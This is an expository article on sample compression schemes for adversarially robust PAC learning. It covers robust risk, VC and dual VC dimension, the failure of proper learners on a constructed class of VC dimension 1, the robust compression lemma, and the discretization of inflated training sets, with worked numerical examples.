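# Sample compression schemes for adversarially robust learning

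## What are robust learning and sample compression?

Adversarially robust learning is the part of machine learning that deals with classifiers whose inputs someone may tamper with. The usual example is an image classifier. Suppose one outputs 1 when a medical scan shows a certain abnormality and 0 when it does not, and it labels a particular scan correctly. Someone then changes each pixel by an amount too small to see, and the classifier outputs the wrong label. The altered scan is called an adversarial example. Work on such attacks goes back more than two decades, but according to *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026), the subject grew rapidly after two papers on image classification, from 2013 and 2015. Since then, arguably the most successful defence in practice has been adversarial training, which fits a network to the training images and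 to adversarially perturbed copies of them.

One question in learning theory is how many training examples a learner needs before its classifier withstands an adversary's changes to most inputs it has never seen. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that a finite number is enough for any class of classifiers with finite VC dimension, a very broad family, whatever changes the adversary may make. Their proof uses a sample compression scheme, a device from the 1980s in which a few of the training examples determine the predictor. Their bound on the number of examples can be exponential in the VC dimension. It remained the best known until Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and then Hanneke and Shaeiri proved linear bounds without compression. They used bagging,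 which takes a vote among predictors trained on random subsamples.

### Clean training data, attacked test inputs

Each input x comes from some space and has a label y, which is 0 or 1. An unknown distribution D generates the pairs (x, y), and the learner receives m independent draws from it. A perturbation map U assigns to each input x a perturbation set U(x), and the adversary may replace x with any z in that set. The learner knows U. For images, the standard choice of U(x) is the set of all z whose every pixel lies within ρ of the corresponding pixel of x, for some small ρ. The theory also allows other choices, such as small rotations of the image, and U(x) may be infinite. Montasser and colleagues require only that it is never empty. If U(x) contains only x, the adversary cannot change the input and the problem becomes ordinary classification.

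In the robust learning treated here, the scans and labels in the training set are uncorrupted draws from D. The adversary acts only at test time, on a fresh example, after the predictor is finished. The learner therefore never sees an attack and has to work out from U what could happen to each example. Montasser and colleagues stress that the training data are clean because, in a different problem with a similar name, the adversary corrupts the training set, for example by planting mislabelled scans. Montasser places that problem in a separate line of work, which began with the noise models of the 1990s.

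The robust risk of a predictor h is the probability that a fresh example has some perturbation that h labels wrongly:

R_U(h; D) = Pr[ h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ], where (x, y) is a draw from D.

If h misclassifies even one perturbation z of an example, however contrived, that example counts as an error. The empirical robust risk is the fraction of the m training examples for which h misclassifies at least one perturbation.

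A classifier that makes no ordinary errors can still have positive robust risk. Suppose x is uniform on [0, 1], y is 1 when x ≥ 0.5, and the adversary can move x by up to 0.1. The classifier that outputs 1 from 0.5 upwards makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but the adversary can push any x between 0.4 and 0.6 across the threshold, so the robust risk is 0.2. Moving the threshold does not lower this risk, because the vulnerable band moves with it. Near the ends of the interval the band shrinks, but the added ordinary errors outweigh the reduction. If the distribution instead has no inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, every threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 has robust risk zero.

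A learner works with a hypothesis class H, a set of candidate predictors such as all thresholds on the line or all neural networks of one architecture. The distribution with the gap is robustly realizable with respect to thresholds, which means that some hypothesis in the class has zero robust risk. The agnostic setting doesn't assume realizability and only requires the learner to come close to the best robust risk in the class, which is 0.2 for the distribution without the gap.

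"Come close" needs two tolerances, an accuracy ε and a confidence δ. In the realizable setting, the sample complexity of H at (ε, δ) is the smallest m for which some learning rule, given m training examples from any robustly realizable distribution, outputs a predictor with robust risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, for example, there may be at most a 1% chance of drawing a training set that leads to a predictor the adversary can fool on more than 5% of fresh examples. In the agnostic setting, D can be any distribution, and the predictor's robust risk must be at most the best robust risk in the class plus ε. In both settings the same m must work for every allowed distribution, and if no m does, the sample complexity is infinite. This is the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model that Valiant introduced in 1984,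 with robust risk in place of the ordinary error rate.

The obvious learning rule is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which chooses a hypothesis from H with the lowest empirical robust risk. In the realizable setting, this hypothesis is correct on every perturbation of every training example. Montasser treats adversarial training as a practical heuristic for RERM.

RERM is also a proper learner, meaning that its output always belongs to H, whereas an improper learner may output any predictor. For example, suppose H is the set of intervals on the line, each of which outputs 1 inside and 0 outside. The majority vote of [0, 3], [0, 1] and [2, 3] outputs 1 on [0, 1] and [2, 3] and 0 in between, which no single interval does. Ordinary classification doesn't require an improper learner, because picking a hypothesis in H with the fewest training errors learns every class of finite VC dimension.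 But Montasser and colleagues found a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, so their compression scheme rebuilds a majority vote.

### VC dimension and its dual

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how freely a hypothesis class H can label points. H shatters a finite set of points if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some hypothesis in H produces exactly that assignment. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that H shatters. Thresholds on the line shatter any single point, because a threshold below the point gives it one label and a threshold above gives it the other. They can't shatter two points a < b, because no threshold outputs 1 at a and 0 at b, so d = 1. In ordinary classification, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

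Sauer's lemma, which goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971 and Sauer in 1972, turns the dimension into a count. On any q points, a class of VC dimension d produces at most

C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, d)

different labellings, where C(q, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of q. For q ≥ d ≥ 1 this sum is at most (eq/d)^d. So the number of labellings grows only polynomially in q, although 2^q labellings are conceivable. On 10 points, thresholds produce 11 labellings out of 1,024. A class with d = 4 produces at most about 4.1 million labellings on 100 points, out of roughly 10^30.

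The dual VC dimension d* swaps the roles of points and hypotheses. Given a list of k hypotheses, each point x gives a row of k labels, one from each hypothesis. The points shatter the list if all 2^k rows occur, and d* is the length of the longest list that they shatter. For thresholds, d* = 1 as well. A single threshold is shattered because it outputs 0 at some points and 1 at others, but two thresholds θ₁ < θ₂ never give the row (0, 1), since any point at or above θ₂ is also above θ₁.

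The two numbers can be far apart, though Assouad proved in 1983 that d* < 2^(d+1). To see why, suppose the points shattered a list of 2^(d+1) hypotheses. We can name each hypothesis with a different string of d + 1 bits. For each position j, there is then a point where every hypothesis outputs the j-th bit of its name. The hypotheses give these d + 1 points every possible labelling, so H shatters them, which contradicts the definition of d.

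Some classes attain the maximum, d* = 2^(d+1) − 1, and *Dual VC Dimension Obstructs Sample Compression by Embeddings* (2024) relies on them. A small example has three hypotheses and eight points, one point for each way the three hypotheses can assign labels. Shattering two points takes four labellings, and three hypotheses give at most three, so d = 1. The eight points shatter all three hypotheses, so d* = 3. The same construction at d = 10 gives d* = 2,047. For many classes that people use, d* is much smaller. Montasser and colleagues point out that for linear separators it grows only in proportion to d.

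The dual dimension matters in robust learning because perturbation sets can be infinite. Sauer's lemma, applied to the dual class, limits how many different sequences of labels a finite list of hypotheses can assign to individual perturbed points.

### Keeping a few examples

Littlestone and Warmuth (1986), in *Relating Data Compression and Learnability*, noticed that in several known learning algorithms a fixed number of the training examples determine the output, and they turned this into a definition. In the version given by Floyd and Warmuth (1995) in *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, a sample compression scheme of size k for a class H consists of two functions. The compression function takes any finite training set whose labels agree with some hypothesis in H and keeps at most k of the examples. The reconstruction function builds a predictor from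 only those examples. The predictor must be correct on the whole original training set, including the discarded examples, but it need not belong to H.

The first example is the class of axis-parallel rectangles in the plane. Each rectangle labels the points inside it 1 and the points outside it 0. The compression function keeps the leftmost, rightmost, lowest and highest positive examples, which are four points, or fewer if one point is extreme in two directions. The reconstruction function returns the smallest axis-parallel rectangle that contains them.

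Suppose a training set has five positive examples, (2, 3), (3, 1.5), (3, 2.5), (4, 3.5) and (4.5, 2), and three negative ones, (0.5, 2), (3, 5) and (6, 3). The scheme drops (3, 2.5) and all the negatives. From the remaining four points, it rebuilds the rectangle that runs from 2 to 4.5 horizontally and from 1.5 to 3.5 vertically, which labels all eight examples correctly.

This works for every such sample. No positive example lies further out than the extreme ones, so the rebuilt rectangle contains them all. The unknown rectangle R that determines the labels contains the kept points, so it also contains the rebuilt rectangle, which is the smallest one around those points. Negative examples lie outside R and are therefore outside the rebuilt rectangle too. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) also covers samples with no positive examples, for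 which the scheme keeps nothing and outputs 0 everywhere.

The scheme's size, four, equals the VC dimension of the class. Rectangles can shatter four points arranged in a diamond, but they can't shatter any five points, because a rectangle that contains their extreme points (at most four) also contains the rest.

"Compression" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the four remaining points let us recover the label of any original point, given its position, but not the positions of the discarded points.

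Littlestone and Warmuth proved that a scheme of fixed size is by itself enough for PAC learning, with no appeal to the VC dimension. Their bound for a scheme of size k is

m ≥ max( (2/ε) ln(1/δ), (4k/ε) ln(4k/ε) + 2k ).

For rectangles with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 820 examples. They also asked whether, conversely, every learnable class has a compression scheme. *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) proved that every such class has one, of size exponential in d.

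The 1986 paper also lets the compression function pass on a little extra information besides the kept examples. For example, 4n points suffice to fix a union of n rectangles if the extra information records which four points belong together. The order of the kept examples can also carry extra information, and the reconstruction function in Montasser and colleagues' scheme depends on that order.

### The robust version

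A robust compression scheme takes a training set on which some hypothesis in H has zero empirical robust risk. It must meet the stricter condition that the rebuilt predictor is correct on every perturbation of every training example.

The ordinary rectangle scheme is not robust. In the example with eight points, suppose the adversary can move each coordinate by up to 0.25. The rebuilt rectangle has its left edge at 2, so the adversary can shift the positive example (2, 3) to (1.9, 3), where the predictor outputs 0. The other three kept points are also on the boundary and fail in the same way. The empirical robust risk is therefore 4/8, although the predictor makes no error on the unperturbed training points.

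For rectangles, the scheme can be made robust by keeping the same four examples but rebuilding the smallest rectangle around their perturbation sets, which moves every edge outwards by 0.25. If some rectangle R is correct on all the perturbations, then R contains the perturbation sets of the four kept examples, so it also contains the enlarged rectangle. The perturbations of negative examples lie outside R and therefore outside the enlarged rectangle. The perturbations of positive examples all lie inside the enlarged rectangle, so this is a robust compression scheme of size four.

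If the perturbation sets are irregular, the leftmost perturbed point may come from a training example that is not itself the leftmost. The scheme has to keep that example, called the *parent* of the perturbed point. If the extreme perturbed points exist, the scheme rebuilds the smallest rectangle around the perturbation sets of at most four parents.

Rectangles are an easier case because there is always a smallest rectangle around a bounded set of points. Classes of finite VC dimension in general lack this property, so Montasser and colleagues use a longer method for them. They first inflate the training set by replacing each example with all of its perturbations, which keep the original example's label. The inflated set is usually infinite, so they discretize it, keeping one representative from each group of perturbed points on which the hypotheses in a certain finite list make the same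 errors. On this finite set they run boosting, a procedure that trains predictors in rounds, shifts weight towards the points that earlier predictors got wrong, and combines the predictors by majority vote. Finally, they keep the small group of original examples from which RERM rebuilds each predictor, so a limited number of clean training examples determine a combined predictor that is correct on the entire inflated set.

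## Why does robust fitting fail, and why does compression avoid the failure?

In ordinary classification, fitting the training set works because of uniform convergence. Once the sample is large enough, all hypotheses in H simultaneously have training errors close to their true errors, so the learner can trust the training error of whichever hypothesis it picks. The required sample size depends on how many patterns of errors the class can produce on the sample, and Sauer's lemma bounds that number.

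RERM would also need uniform convergence for the robust risk. Let the robust loss of h on an example (x, y) be 1 if h misclassifies some z in U(x), and 0 otherwise. The robust loss class consists of these loss functions, one for each h in H. If this class has finite VC dimension, RERM learns H robustly from a number of examples that grows linearly with that dimension. According to Montasser and colleagues, every earlier guarantee for robust learning that they knew of relied on uniform convergence. Finite VC dimension of H does not ensure that the robust loss class has finite VC dimension, because there are classes of VC dimension 1 whose robust loss classes have arbitrarily large VC dimension.

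### Simple labels, complicated losses

Suppose the inputs are real numbers and the adversary can move x by up to 1. The points 3 and 6 then have disjoint perturbation sets, [2, 4] and [5, 7]. Montasser and colleagues build one hypothesis for each string of two bits. If the first bit is 1, the hypothesis gets a private point in [2, 4], which it labels 0 and every other hypothesis labels 1. If the second bit is 1, it gets a private point in [5, 7]. It labels everything else 1, including 3 and 6 themselves. (Their paper writes the two labels as −1 and +1.) One possible choice of private points is this:

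| Hypothesis | Points it labels 0 | Robust loss on (3, 1) | Robust loss on (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | none | 0 | 0 |
| h₁₀ | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| h₀₁ | 5.5 | 0 | 1 |
| h₁₁ | 3.5 and 6.5 | 1 | 1 |

All four hypotheses classify the unperturbed examples (3, 1) and (6, 1) correctly, but their robust losses on the two examples form all four possible patterns, so the robust loss class shatters the pair.

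H itself can't shatter any two points. If both points are private to the same hypothesis, like 3.5 and 6.5, every hypothesis gives them equal labels. If they are private to different hypotheses, like 2.5 and 5.5, no hypothesis labels both 0. A point private to no hypothesis always gets the label 1. The VC dimension is therefore 1.

The same construction works for m points with disjoint perturbation sets. It uses 2^m hypotheses, half of which need a private point in any given perturbation set. Each set must therefore hold 2^(m−1) private points, and an interval has room for them. H still has VC dimension 1, but the robust loss class shatters all m examples, so its VC dimension is at least m.

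Suppose the class is built on 1,000 points and D is uniform over them, always with label 1. After 100 training examples, at least 900 points remain unseen. One of the hypotheses has a private point near every unseen point and none near any training example. Its empirical robust risk is 0, so RERM may return it, even though its robust risk is at least 0.9.

### No proper learner does better

In that example, an RERM learner could still succeed by always preferring the hypothesis whose bits are all 0, which has no private points and is perfectly robust. Montasser and colleagues rule this out by building the class on 3m points and keeping only the hypotheses with exactly m ones in their bit strings, so every hypothesis fails on exactly m of the 3m points. The distribution is uniform over 2m of the points, all with label 1, and the learner doesn't know which 2m. The problem is still robustly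 realizable, because one hypothesis has private points only near the m points that never occur.

The smallest case has three points, 3, 6 and 9, and three hypotheses, each with one private point. The distribution is uniform over two of the three points. A learner that gets a single training example, say (3, 1), can rule out the hypothesis that fails near 3. Of the other two, one has robust risk 0 and the other has robust risk 1/2, but the example doesn't determine which is which. If the point left out of the distribution is equally likely to be 6 or 9, the learner's expected robust risk is at least 1/4.

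The general case gives the same figure. Suppose the learner has seen m different points (repeats leave it with less information). Of the 2m unseen points, m can occur and m can't, and given this sample every such split is equally likely. The hypothesis the learner returns must fail on m points. Even if all of these are unseen, on average half of them, m/2, can occur. Each of those has probability 1/(2m), so the expected robust risk is at least (m/2) · 1/(2m) = 1/4.

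This is an average over distributions, so any proper learning rule has expected robust risk of at least 1/4 on at least one of them. Let p be the probability, over the draw of the training set, that the risk exceeds 1/8. Since the risk is never above 1, its expectation is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For this to reach 1/4, p must be at least 1/7. So for every m there is a class of VC dimension 1 such that, for any proper learner given m examples, there is a robustly realizable distribution on which its robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

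With many more than m examples, the learner would eventually receive all 2m points and could then pick the right hypothesis. Each of these classes is properly learnable, but the number of examples required grows with m. To build a single class that no proper learner can learn from any number of examples, Montasser and colleagues combine the classes for m = 1, 2, 3, … on separate sets of points X₁, X₂, X₃, …. They also change each hypothesis built for X_m so that it outputs 0 on the points of all the other sets. A hypothesis built for the wrong set then fails on every example with label 1 from X_m, so it doesn't help the learner. Each pair of points still misses at least one of the four labellings, so the combined class has VC dimension 1, but its sample complexity for proper learners is infinite.

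According to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), this impossibility theorem applies to RERM and every other M-estimator, which is a rule that picks the hypothesis in H with the lowest average of some loss over the training set. Replacing the 0-or-1 robust loss with a smoother one, as adversarial training does in practice, therefore doesn't help. The construction needs exponentially many private points in each perturbation set, so the size of these sets matters. If every set has at most k members, Montasser and colleagues conclude from the construction only that the number of examples a proper learner needs must sometimes include a factor of log k.

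### A vote among three hypotheses

No two distinct hypotheses in the class on 3m points share a private point, so at most one of any three outputs 0 at a given input. The majority vote of the three therefore outputs 1 everywhere and has zero robust risk under every hard distribution, although each hypothesis alone can have robust risk as high as 1/2. The majority vote isn't in the class, because every member of the class has a private point.

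The learner doesn't need the training set for this. In the combined class, it needs one example to identify which X_m the distribution uses, and can then take any three hypotheses built for that set. The proper learner fails in this construction because its output must belong to H, and more data wouldn't help.

Montasser describes the difference between one hypothesis and a vote as a change in the order of two operations. The adversary can look for a perturbation that fools a single hypothesis output by RERM, but to fool a vote, the same perturbation has to fool half of the voters at once.

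In the example with private points, suppose we run RERM on a huge number of independent samples of n examples each and take a majority vote of the outputs. If the vote errs at some perturbation z, more than half of the runs returned the one hypothesis to which z is private. RERM can return a hypothesis only if it makes no robust error on the sample, which for a hypothesis with robust risk r has probability (1 − r)^n. For that to exceed 1/2, r must be below ln 2/n, or about 0.7/n. At most one hypothesis can be the output of more than half of the runs, so the vote's robust risk is also below 0.7/n. With m = n = 100, this is under 0.7%, while a single run of RERM has an expected robust risk of at least 25% on the worst of the distributions. Montasser's proof for bagging extends this effect to every class of finite VC dimension.

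### Which classes a proper learner can handle

The hard class is artificial, and it's fair to ask how much it has to do with the classes that people use. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, gave a condition under which RERM works. They split the robust errors of a hypothesis h into two parts. One is the set of examples that h misclassifies without any perturbation. The other is the margin area of h, the set of inputs x for which h labels some member of U(x) differently from x itself. The margin areas of all the hypotheses in H form the margin class. If H and its margin class both have finite VC dimension, and D is the sum of the two dimensions, then RERM learns H robustly from a number of examples of order

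(D log D + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

even in the agnostic setting. The authors believe that most natural classes and perturbation sets meet this condition. Their example is linear predictors against an adversary who can move the input by a bounded distance.

In the hard class, every hypothesis is correct on all the unperturbed points, so its robust risk comes entirely from its margin area. Ashtiani and colleagues show that the learner lacks information about this area. Suppose an oracle gave the learner the exact probability of each hypothesis's margin area. In the realizable setting, the learner could discard every hypothesis whose margin area has positive probability and return any of the rest that fits the training labels. It would need only about (d + log(1/δ))/ε labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the margin class. When the margin class has infinite VC dimension, no fixed number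 of examples is generally enough to estimate these probabilities.

There is also a condition on H alone that works for every perturbation map. The projection number of H is the smallest whole number p ≥ 2 for which the following holds. For any finite list of hypotheses from H, some hypothesis in H agrees with their majority vote at every point where less than a fraction 1/p of the list dissents. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that a class with finite projection number has a proper robust learner in the realizable setting, with a number of examples of order

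(p d log p + log(1/δ)) / ε.

The learner takes a vote among many outputs of RERM and replaces it with a nearby member of H. The hard class has no nearby member. If the list contains every hypothesis on the 3m points once, at most one of them differs from the majority at any point, and the vote outputs 1 everywhere, which no hypothesis in the class does. The projection number is therefore at least the number of hypotheses in the class, about 30 million for m = 10, and it is infinite for the combined class.

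Relaxing the task has only partly restored proper learning. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) studies losses softer than the worst case over U(x) and proves that, for one natural choice, finite VC dimension is still not enough for proper learning. Another relaxation, called tolerance, compares the learner with the best hypothesis when that hypothesis faces a somewhat stronger adversary than the learner does. In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) found a learner whose sample complexity is linear in d, but its output is only "almost proper", meaning it resembles a hypothesis in H. Hanneke and Shaeiri report that, even with tolerance, fully proper learning is impossible for some classes of VC dimension 1.

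The question is open for neural networks. Their robust error is often much higher on test data than on training data, and Hanneke and Shaeiri mention experiments in which longer adversarial training lowered the robust training loss but made networks less robust on new data. We would expect this kind of behaviour if uniform convergence failed, but it isn't evidence that networks contain anything like the private points. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any interesting network architecture has a gap between proper and improper robust learning.

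### The robust compression lemma

An improper learner needs a guarantee other than uniform convergence. A vote of hypotheses that is correct on every perturbation of every training example could still do badly on new examples, and there are more possible votes than hypotheses. Compression provides the guarantee by limiting how many training examples the vote depends on.

Fix a reconstruction function φ for ordered sequences of k examples before drawing any data. The lemma of Montasser and colleagues concerns m > k independent draws from a distribution D. With probability at least 1 − δ, every sequence of k training examples from which φ rebuilds a predictor with zero empirical robust risk satisfies

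R_U(rebuilt predictor; D) ≤ (k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

The proof follows Littlestone and Warmuth's argument for ordinary compression, with the robust loss in place of the ordinary one. It starts with k positions chosen without looking at the data, such as the 5th, 17th and 40th training examples for k = 3. These three examples determine the rebuilt predictor. The other m − 3 examples had no influence on it, so they are a fresh test set of independent draws from D.

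For general k, suppose the rebuilt predictor has robust risk above ε. Each test example then has a probability below 1 − ε of being safe, meaning the predictor is correct on all its perturbations. The probability that all m − k are safe is below (1 − ε)^(m−k), which is at most e^(−ε(m−k)).

In reality the learner looks at the data first and keeps whichever k examples suit it. There are m^k ordered ways to choose k positions out of m, if repeats count. By the union bound, the probability that any of these choices gives a predictor with robust risk above ε and zero empirical robust risk is at most

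m^k · e^(−ε(m−k)).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound in the lemma.

As an example, take k = 20, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01. Then k ln m is about 184.2 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, and dividing their sum by m − k = 9,980 gives about 0.0189. So with probability at least 99%, a predictor that is determined by 20 of the 10,000 examples and withstands the adversary on all 10,000 has robust risk of at most about 1.9%. Nearly all of this bound comes from letting the learner choose the 20 examples after seeing the data. If the learner had fixed their positions in advance, the bound would be about 0.05%.

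The bound grows quickly with k. It is about 19% at k = 200 and exceeds 100% at k = 2,000, which makes it useless. More data tightens the bound if k stays fixed. With k = 20 and m = 100,000, it falls to about 0.23%. The lemma doesn't guarantee that a suitable φ with a small k exists, and most of Montasser and colleagues' proof is about finding one by boosting.

The bound is larger partly because φ may depend on the order of the kept examples. The robust lemma therefore counts sequences, whereas Floyd and Warmuth count subsets for ordinary schemes in which order doesn't matter. Counting subsets would lower the 1.9% to about 1.5%. The logarithm is harder to remove. Floyd and Warmuth point out that for some classes of VC dimension d, a learner based on a compression scheme of size d needs on the order of (d/ε) log(1/ε) examples. Ordinary classification is a special case of robust learning, so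 no general argument from compression alone can remove this factor from the robust bound.

### Why the size of the robust loss class doesn't matter

The proof uses the robust loss only to determine whether each test example is safe, and it doesn't depend on how many patterns of robust losses H can produce. The union bound covers the m^k predictors that φ can build from this training set, which is 10^80 in the example. A uniform convergence argument has to cover every pattern of losses in the class, and on 10,000 examples the hard class can produce 2^10,000 patterns, or about 10^3,010. With that number in place of m^k, the union bound would guarantee only that the robust risk is at most about 69%.

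The lemma places no restriction on φ, so it also applies to a rule that always rebuilds a member of H. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because such a rule cannot succeed with a small k on the hard class. Suppose it could always rebuild a hypothesis with zero empirical robust risk from k of the m examples. Choosing those examples and applying φ would be a proper learning rule, so for some distribution its robust risk would exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The lemma's bound at δ = 1/7 therefore can't be below 1/8. For m = 10,000, this forces k to be at least 134, and the minimum k grows roughly like m/(8 ln m) while the VC dimension stays at 1.

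A proper rule has to keep so many examples because every hypothesis in the hard class fails on m of the 3m points, and a robustly correct one must fail only on points absent from the training set. Which points those are depends on the whole training set, and a few kept examples don't determine them. For the hard distributions in the combined class, however, an improper φ needs only one kept example to identify X_m and rebuild the vote of three hypotheses, so k = 1.

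### Why the kept points must be original examples

The lemma would be false if the learner could keep perturbed points, even though those are the points its predictor must get right. Suppose the 3m points of the hard class lie at 3, 6, 9 and so on, and the adversary can again move an input by up to 1. A learner could run RERM on the full training set, take one training example x, and shift it to the right by a number below 1 whose first 3m binary digits record which of the points occurred in the training set. The shifted point is an allowed perturbation of x. From this one point, a reconstruction function could find x (the nearest multiple of 3), read off the digits, run RERM again and recover the same hypothesis.

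That would look like compression to a single point with zero empirical robust risk. With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the formula would give a bound on the robust risk below 0.14%. But the impossibility theorem shows that, for some distribution, the robust risk exceeds 12.5% with probability at least 1/7.

Two steps of the proof fail here. The shifted point depends on all m examples, so the remaining m − 1 are not an independent test of what φ builds from it. The perturbation set is an interval, so the learner can choose from infinitely many points, and a union bound over m^k choices does not cover them. Original training examples avoid both problems because they are independent draws from D and there are only m of them.

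The learner loses no information about the perturbations by keeping only the original examples, because the reconstruction function can use U to regenerate the perturbations from them. To get a hypothesis that is correct at a perturbed point z, the learner keeps the original example that z came from and runs RERM on it. The learner can therefore use perturbed points to search for good predictors, as long as it records the original example for each point it used.

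## How does an infinite inflated training set become a finite one?

Montasser and colleagues adapted their robust scheme from Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme for ordinary classification. (*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) has since reduced the size of ordinary schemes from exponential in d to order d² log² d.) Boosting can't run on an infinite inflated set, because it keeps a weight for every point and needs more rounds as the number of points grows. Montasser and colleagues therefore first replace the infinite set with a finite one, constructed so that a vote that is correct on the finite set is also correct on the infinite one.

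Suppose four training examples lie on a line at 0, 3, 6 and 9, the first two with label 0 and the last two with label 1. The adversary can move an input by up to 1, so the perturbation sets are [−1, 1], [2, 4], [5, 7] and [8, 10]. H is the class of thresholds.

### The inflated set and its labels

The inflated set contains every perturbation of every training example, together with that example's label. For the four training examples, it consists of all numbers in [−1, 1] and [2, 4], with label 0, and all numbers in [5, 7] and [8, 10], with label 1. A predictor has zero empirical robust risk on the four examples exactly when it makes no ordinary error on this infinite set.

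If perturbation sets overlap, a point can have several parents. Montasser and colleagues number the training examples from 1 to m and give each perturbed point the label of its lowest-numbered parent. Suppose there were a fifth example at 2, also with label 0. The point 2.5 would then be a perturbation of both the second example, at 3, and the fifth, so it would get the second example's label.

In the realizable setting, parents of the same point have the same label, so the rule's choice of parent doesn't affect the label. Some hypothesis h* in H has zero robust risk, so with probability 1 it is correct on every perturbation of every training example. If z lies in both U(xᵢ) and U(xⱼ), then h*(z) equals both yᵢ and yⱼ, so yᵢ = yⱼ. The numbering only determines which example the learner keeps when it needs a parent of z, and any other parent would work as well. *Adversarially Robust Learning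 with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) omits the rule and pairs each perturbed point with the labels of all its parents, which gives the same set.

A stronger adversary could create a conflict. If it could move inputs by up to 2, the examples at 3 and 6 would have perturbation sets [1, 5] and [4, 8]. The point 4.5 lies in both sets, so it would need label 0 as a perturbation of 3 and label 1 as a perturbation of 6, and no predictor would have zero empirical robust risk. A robustly realizable distribution produces such a sample with probability 0.

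### A finite pool of hypotheses

Laying a fine grid over each perturbation set would make the inflated set finite, but a predictor can be correct at every grid point and still fail between two grid points. In the hard class with private points, a hypothesis errs at only one point of a perturbation set, and a grid fixed in advance can easily miss that point.

A safer rule is to let one point stand for another only if every hypothesis that may take part in the final vote is correct on both or wrong on both. But if all thresholds may take part, this rule merges no points. For example, 3.2 and 3.4 have to stay separate because the threshold at 3.3 is correct at 3.2 and wrong at 3.4. Every other pair of inflated points also has a threshold that is correct on one and wrong on the other.

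Montasser and colleagues therefore restrict the vote to a finite pool of hypotheses before they merge anything. They fix a deterministic version of RERM and a number n, run RERM on every n-element subset of the training set, and collect the outputs. The pool has at most

C(m, n) ≤ (em/n)^n

members, because that is the number of subsets. The number n is a fixed multiple of d, large enough that boosting will find every hypothesis it needs in the pool.

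In the example, let n = 2. Suppose RERM puts the threshold in the middle of the gap between the perturbations with label 0 and those with label 1. If both examples have the same label, it puts the threshold half a unit beyond their perturbations, on the side where the other label would be. The six pairs give these thresholds:

| Examples given to RERM | Where the threshold can go | Threshold chosen |
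|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | above 4 | 4.5 |
| 0 and 6 | between 1 and 5 | 3 |
| 0 and 9 | between 1 and 8 | 4.5 |
| 3 and 6 | between 4 and 5 | 4.5 |
| 3 and 9 | between 4 and 8 | 6 |
| 6 and 9 | below 5 | 4.5 |

The pool consists of the thresholds 3, 4.5 and 6. Each is correct on all perturbations of the pair that produced it, but it may fail on the other examples. The threshold at 3 misclassifies the training example at 3 even without a perturbation. The threshold at 6 is correct on the example at 6, but the adversary can move that example to 5.5, where the threshold misclassifies it. Both thresholds have an empirical robust risk of 1/4.

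The pool is also convenient for compression because RERM is deterministic, so n original examples are enough to determine each member. Building the whole pool takes a lot of computation, on the order of m^d calls to RERM according to Montasser.

### Merging points on which the pool makes the same errors

The pool's errors on the inflated set can be written as a table with one row for each inflated point and one column for each pool member. An entry is 1 if the pool member misclassifies the point and 0 otherwise. The table has infinitely many rows, but only finitely many distinct ones, because it has finitely many columns. The learner groups points with identical rows and keeps one representative from each group, along with its label and its parent. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially-Robust PAC Learnability* (2022) explains the reduction to a finite set with a similar matrix.

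The example has three groups:

| Inflated points in the group | Pool members that err | Representative |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1], [2, 3), [6, 7] and [8, 10] | none | 0 |
| [3, 4] | the threshold at 3 | 3.5 |
| [5, 6) | the threshold at 6 | 5.5 |

Any other point in a group would represent it equally well. The group without errors contains points of both labels because the table records errors rather than outputs.

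It is enough to check the representatives. Take any list of T pool members, with repeats allowed, and suppose that at each representative more than half of the list is correct. Let z be any inflated point, with label y, and let z′ be the representative of its group. The rows for z and z′ are identical, so a pool member is correct at z exactly when it is correct at z′. More than half of the list therefore outputs y at z, and the majority vote is correct there. Since z was arbitrary, the vote has zero empirical robust risk on the original training set.

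Each inflated point has the same share of correct voters as its representative, so if at least 60% of the voters in the list are correct at every representative, at least 60% are correct at every inflated point.

In the example, at most one of the three pool members is wrong in any group, so their majority vote is correct on all four intervals. We can also check this directly, because a majority vote among three thresholds is the same as the middle threshold, which here is at 4.5 and separates [2, 4] from [5, 7].

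The guarantee covers only votes among pool members. The threshold at 3.8 isn't in the pool. It is correct at the representatives 0, 3.5 and 5.5, but the adversary can move the training example at 3 to 3.9, where this threshold wrongly outputs 1. The learner therefore has to run RERM on the representatives' parents, because an ordinary learning algorithm run on the three representatives could return a threshold like this one.

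The learner must also find the representatives without checking infinitely many points. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* gives a method that needs only an attack procedure, which takes a predictor and a training example and either returns a perturbation that the predictor misclassifies or reports that there is none. For a training example (x, y), the learner starts a list that contains only x. It then builds an artificial predictor that outputs y at a point only if the pool's errors there, with y as the correct label, match its errors at some point on the list. Any perturbation that fools this predictor must have a new row, so the learner adds the perturbation to the list and repeats the process. When the attack finds nothing more, the list has a point for every row that occurs in U(x).

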